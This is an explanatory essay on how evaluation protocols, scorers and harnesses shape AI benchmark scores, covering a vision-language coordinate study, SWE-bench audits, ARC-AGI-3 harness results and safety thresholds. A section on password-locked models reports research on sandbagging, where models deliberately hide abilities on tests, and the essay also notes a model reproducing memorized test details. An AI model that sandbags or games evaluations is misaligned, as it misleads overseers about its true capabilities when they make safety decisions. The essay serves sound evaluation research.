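A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score also depends on the evaluation protocol, which includes the prompt, the form of the answer, the scorer (the program or person that marks it) and the harness. The harness is the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its earlier steps and gives it any tools. A protocol that stays the same for every model is a fixed readout, much like cosine similarity for an encoder, so a low score can come from the model or from the protocol.

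### Where the comparison with frozen encoders stops

A probe reads vectors that the encoder has already computed, so it can't add information about a particular input to them. A prompt or harness acts before and during the model's computation, so changing it changes the vectors. A web search can also bring in facts the model never learned, and a code interpreter can do calculations the model can't do alone.

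Suppose a model multiplies two 12-digit numbers correctly 5% of the time when it must answer immediately, 60% of the time when it may write out its working, and always when it has a calculator. The model produces the working itself, so the second score shows an ability that the first protocol missed. The third score measures the model and the calculator together, but it is still the right score for predicting what people can do with a product that includes both.

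The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training in order to measure them. Because this definition includes enhancement, an elicited score needs a description of what the evaluator added.

### One question with three sets of answers

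Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, a single-author preprint, changed only the description of the answer options. The main test used 200 photographs from COCO, a public collection. Each prompt named an object, such as a microwave, and listed the nine cells of a 3-by-3 grid as numbered options. The model had to reply with the number of the cell that contained the object, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. In a picture 640 pixels wide and 426 high, the three descriptions of the middle-right cell were:

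- English: "middle-right"
- pixels: (533, 213)
- normalized coordinates, which run from 0 to 999 in both directions: (833, 500)

The prompts with coordinates also explained the axes and the units.

| Model | English (%) | Pixels (%) | Normalized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 94.5 | 79.0 | 94.0 |
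| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 34.0 | 22.0 |

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, scored 48.5 points lower with pixels than with English. The gap was similar for small and large objects, and it grew to 52 points when the model ran at higher numerical precision.

The two Qwen models are nearly tied in English. The older Qwen2.5-VL leads by 39 points in pixels and trails by 54.5 in normalized coordinates. Each model does better in the units its technical report describes. These reversals are far larger than the changes in rank among image encoders when researchers replaced linear probes with attentive probes.

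Qwen2.5-VL's 5.0% is below chance, apparently because the model treats normalized coordinates as pixels. For an object at pixel (533, 213), the center of the middle-right cell, the correct option is (833, 500), which would lie outside the picture if the numbers were pixels. The closest option would then be (500, 167), which stands for the top-center cell. The model chose the option that this mistake predicts in 53% of the photographs, compared with about 12% expected from its general preferences among the options. Frontera Del Valle found this only after ten other explanations had failed, but the effect is too large to be a result of testing eleven explanations. The model can locate the objects and match them to coordinates even though its score is below chance.

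The preprint's full title calls the problem a readout limit. That is a fair objection to concluding from the 20% figure that Qwen3-VL can't find objects. But the prompts stated the units, so the model's failure to use them is also a weakness, and it would affect software that needs pixel positions.

Frontera Del Valle also reports that coordinates lower accuracy only slightly when they appear in the question. Asked to choose among six objects, Qwen3-VL was right 92.5% of the time when the question gave a pixel position and 96.0% when it gave the position in English. This may not show that the model can use coordinates, because it could often pick the one listed object that it saw in the picture. In the preprint's sample prompt, the alternatives to the microwave include a kite and a baseball glove. The model even scored 93.5% when a wrong position name stood beside the coordinate. A test on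 four colored squares is harder to solve this way, since several of the listed colors are present, and its results suggest that coordinates lower accuracy in both the question and the answers. Pixel positions in the question lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 76.7%, and pixel positions in the answers lowered it from 70.8% to 42.5%.

Two models showed no significant gap between English and pixels, Qwen2.5-VL, whose 9-point loss could be due to chance, and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o lost 17 points under normalized coordinates, or 34 of 200 photographs, which would be statistically significant however much the two sets of correct answers overlapped. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Gemini's loss in pixels from 15.5 points to 11.1. The preprint calls Gemini and GPT-4o frontier models, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Gemini model tested is from Google's lighter Flash line, so the size of the effect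 in the strongest current models is unknown.

### Swapping the names

Putting the correct English name beside each pixel coordinate raised Qwen3-VL's score from 20% to 39%. The model might have used the coordinates with some help, or it might have read only the names. To find out, Frontera Del Valle attached a wrong name to every coordinate, so that the bottom-right cell might appear as "(533, 355) [top-right]". Each photograph then had one option with the right coordinate and another with the right name. The preprint defines a notation's readership as

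ρ = (share of answers that follow the coordinate) / (1/K),

where K is the number of options. A value near 1 means that the model follows the coordinate no more often than chance.

With pixel coordinates, Qwen3-VL followed the coordinate in 16% of the photographs and the name in 25%, which gives ρ = 1.44. With normalized coordinates, it followed the coordinate in 45% and the name in 14%, which gives ρ = 4.05. In a separate test, the options were colors written as angles on a color wheel, and the model followed the angle 5% of the time and the name 75%. Adding the correct name beside an angle had raised accuracy in that test, evidently because the model was reading the name.

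Readership did not predict accuracy. Frontera Del Valle registered a prediction that two new notations, percentages and grid references such as A1, would score below pixels because their readership was lower. Grid references scored 31% and percentages 23%, both above the 20% for pixels. The swapped names can show that a model uses a notation, but not how well it would do with that notation alone.

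### Scorers that reject correct answers

Five times during this work, Frontera Del Valle measured a capable model as incapable because of a mistake in the test:

- SmolVLM-2B answered "Green" with a capital letter and a leading space, while the scorer looked for "green". The model scored 16% to 30%, close to chance.
- Two models began every number with the same token, a space, so a scorer that read only the first token could not tell their answers apart.
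- The answer key was wrong for 7 of 24 test colors. The model correctly called them brown, green or blue, and the key had yellow, orange or purple.
- One program compared an option's place in the shuffled list with its place in the original list, which put four models at chance at once.
- One model could produce only eight tokens, used them all for reasoning and returned ten empty answers out of ten.

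The scores alone revealed none of these errors, and the raw answers made them obvious.

Much larger projects have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

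In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The slow progress near the top may therefore have had little to do with programming ability.

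OpenAI also found errors that inflate scores. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or official solutions, so that material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, its written reasoning reproduced the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention.

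The audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if they passed every sound task, at least 56 of the tasks they passed were broken by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and so has an interest in how people judge them, but its audits found flaws that inflate scores as well as flaws that lower them.

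### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that makes the benchmark, published two sets of results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

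| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter harness (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. OpenAI designed both features for its own models. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

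ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels.

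OpenAI had argued against using a generic harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. With its reasoning retained and summaries used instead of deletion, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says its products already use these settings.

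Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so this looks more like revealing an ability than adding one. But the harness does supply memory, and the Standard harness partly tests whether a model can manage without it. Outside evaluators also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own programs, and describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

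Comparisons between models are misleading when the harnesses differ. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the difference is 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a very large improvement.

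### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so it is hard to say how much an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. They train a password-locked model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is then

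(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a model scores 25% when locked, 70% with the password and 61% after elicitation without it, the method has recovered 80%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers a hidden ability, even when the demonstrations cover only a narrow subject. These demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the model the whole ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, also often worked but was less reliable.

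*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduces a kind of password-locked model that is more resistant to elicitation. The method, based on circuit breaking, trains the model so that both its internal vectors and its answers differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant kind. An evaluator who tried only steering would have reported that all of these models lacked the ability.

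*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of locked model to study sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. It relies on prefilling, a simple method in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's response. This recovers part of the hidden ability without demonstrations or training.

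Experiments on password-locked models can show that an elicitation method is too weak, but not that a successful method would find every capability in another model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hold back because of their own goals or reasoning. Password-locking also differs from the ordinary failures in this section, such as unfamiliar units or a harness that deletes the model's notes.

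### What papers disclose and what institutes ask for

Most academic papers don't give enough information to judge how hard the researchers tried to elicit a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details and could obtain the full text of 4,766 papers. The table counts each setting only for papers to which it applies.

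| Stated in the full text | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2 |

The last figure was higher for papers from 2026, but still only 3%. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. A reader who learns that "AI" failed a medical test often can't find out whether the model was allowed to reason.

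The audit also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available ones, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median lag was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For this estimate, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that most evaluations took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model in the index, the median was 3.52 points. They did not rerun any evaluations, so they can't say how many of the reported failures would disappear with a newer model or better settings.

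Public institutes ask for more disclosure, but their guidance is mostly voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST requests comments on a draft guide, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends marking all models' answers by the same criteria but lets the prompts and settings depend on the purpose, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. Evaluators who adjust the protocol should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

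The network's guide also mentions a stronger rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories must show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid, both within the test and beyond it. They must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art, a standard that will rise as methods improve.

### Bounds, rankings, trends and thresholds

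Let S(m, p) be the score of model m under protocol p, and let C(m) be its highest score under any protocol in a stated set. The elicitation gap is

e(m, p) = C(m) − S(m, p).

It can't be negative if p belongs to the set. C depends on which protocols the set includes, just as usable information depends on the class of readouts. A set with web search and fine-tuning can give a much higher value than one with prompts alone.

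A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's ability, apart from sampling error, if every accepted answer is correct and the model didn't memorize or guess it. The SWE-bench audits show how contaminated tasks and weak tests can raise a score above the model's true ability. A benchmark can therefore underestimate a model on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

For two models A and B under the same protocol,

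S(A, p) − S(B, p) = [C(A) − C(B)] − [e(A, p) − e(B, p)].

A ranking of two models is reliable only if their elicitation gaps differ by less than their abilities do. Across three protocols (English, pixels and normalized coordinates), Qwen3-VL's best score is 0.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's. The comparison is unfair in either coordinate format, even though both models get the same prompts. In pixels, Qwen3-VL scores 48.5 points below its best and Qwen2.5-VL scores 9 points below its best, so Qwen3-VL trails by 39 points. In normalized coordinates, the gaps are 9 points for Qwen3-VL and 63 for Qwen2.5-VL, so Qwen3-VL leads by 54.5 points.

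The same equation applies to comparisons between a developer's old and new models. Suppose the best achievable score rises from 60% to 70%, while the gap under a fixed protocol shrinks from 30 points to 5 because the new model handles the format better. The reported score then rises by 35 points, from 30% to 65%, although the underlying ability grew by only 10. If the developer trains the new model for a different interface, the gap can widen and hide real progress.

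Underestimation matters most for safety thresholds. OpenAI states that evaluation results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its model scores 35%. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, the company needs evidence that the elicitation gap is under 15 points. In two striking but atypical cases, Qwen3-VL's gap in pixels was more than 45 points, and the choice of harness changed Astra's score by 45 points at high reasoning effort.

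The relevant protocols depend on who might misuse the model and what access they have. An evaluation of an open model should include fine-tuning, because anyone can download and train the weights. An evaluation of a closed model should at least cover the prompts, tools and settings available to its users.

### The case for fixed protocols

Evaluators have good reason not to search for the best protocol for every model, because the search can inflate scores. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, a score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score, its expected value is about 65%, assuming the errors are independent. The errors are usually correlated because all the prompts use the same questions, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes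 this inflation.

Searching for the best evaluation settings favors whoever has the most resources for the search. A developer knows which settings suit its own model and may search less thoroughly for those that suit a competitor's. ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. It turns tools off by default, declares any exceptions, and tells developers not to use its evaluations to improve their models iteratively.

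Cost is a weaker argument for a single fixed protocol than it seems. Running one protocol is cheaper than running twenty, which matters to small organizations. ARC Prize's policy caps an evaluation run at $10,000, although every Astra run in the table above cost more than that. But a badly matched protocol can also waste money, since the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

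Sometimes an evaluator wants to know only how a model performs under a fixed protocol. A hospital that will use a model with one interface and no tools needs the model's score under those conditions, even if a specialist could get better answers from it. The score from the fixed protocol is also the only one that can be compared directly with past results.

A fixed protocol measures performance under stated conditions well, but it is a poor way to rule out an ability. It helps to report two scores, as ARC Prize does. The fixed-protocol score allows comparisons between models, and the elicited score gives a better lower bound on ability. The difference between them also shows how sensitive the result is to the protocol.

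### What a report should state

A low score is easier to interpret when the report gives the following information.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date, reasoning setting and output limit | A short limit can cut off the answer, and a result for one version may not apply to another |
| Full prompts, including how they describe the options and units | A model may have the ability but be unable to use the notation |
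| Score for the same questions with a second, plainly worded set of options | A large difference comes from the format |
| What the harness keeps, summarizes or deletes, and which tools it provides | Lost notes can hide an ability, and tools can add one |
| Unreadable answers and refusals, counted separately from wrong answers | These failures don't show that the model lacks the answer |
| Raw outputs, and a human check of a sample of answers marked wrong | Scoring errors are often visible only there |
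| Share of tasks that reviewers have confirmed to be solvable and correctly marked | Broken tasks lower the highest score that a correct model can reach |
| Elicitation methods tried, the effort spent on each model, and the questions used to choose among them | A single prompt is weak evidence of absence, and tuning on the test questions inflates the score |

A control task would also help by testing whether the model can use the answer format. In the COCO test, the evaluator could tell the model in words that the object is in the middle-right cell and ask it to choose the matching pixel coordinate. If the model fails, its low score on the photographs doesn't show that it can't see where the object is. If it succeeds, the low score is less likely to come from the format and more likely to come from a weakness in locating objects.
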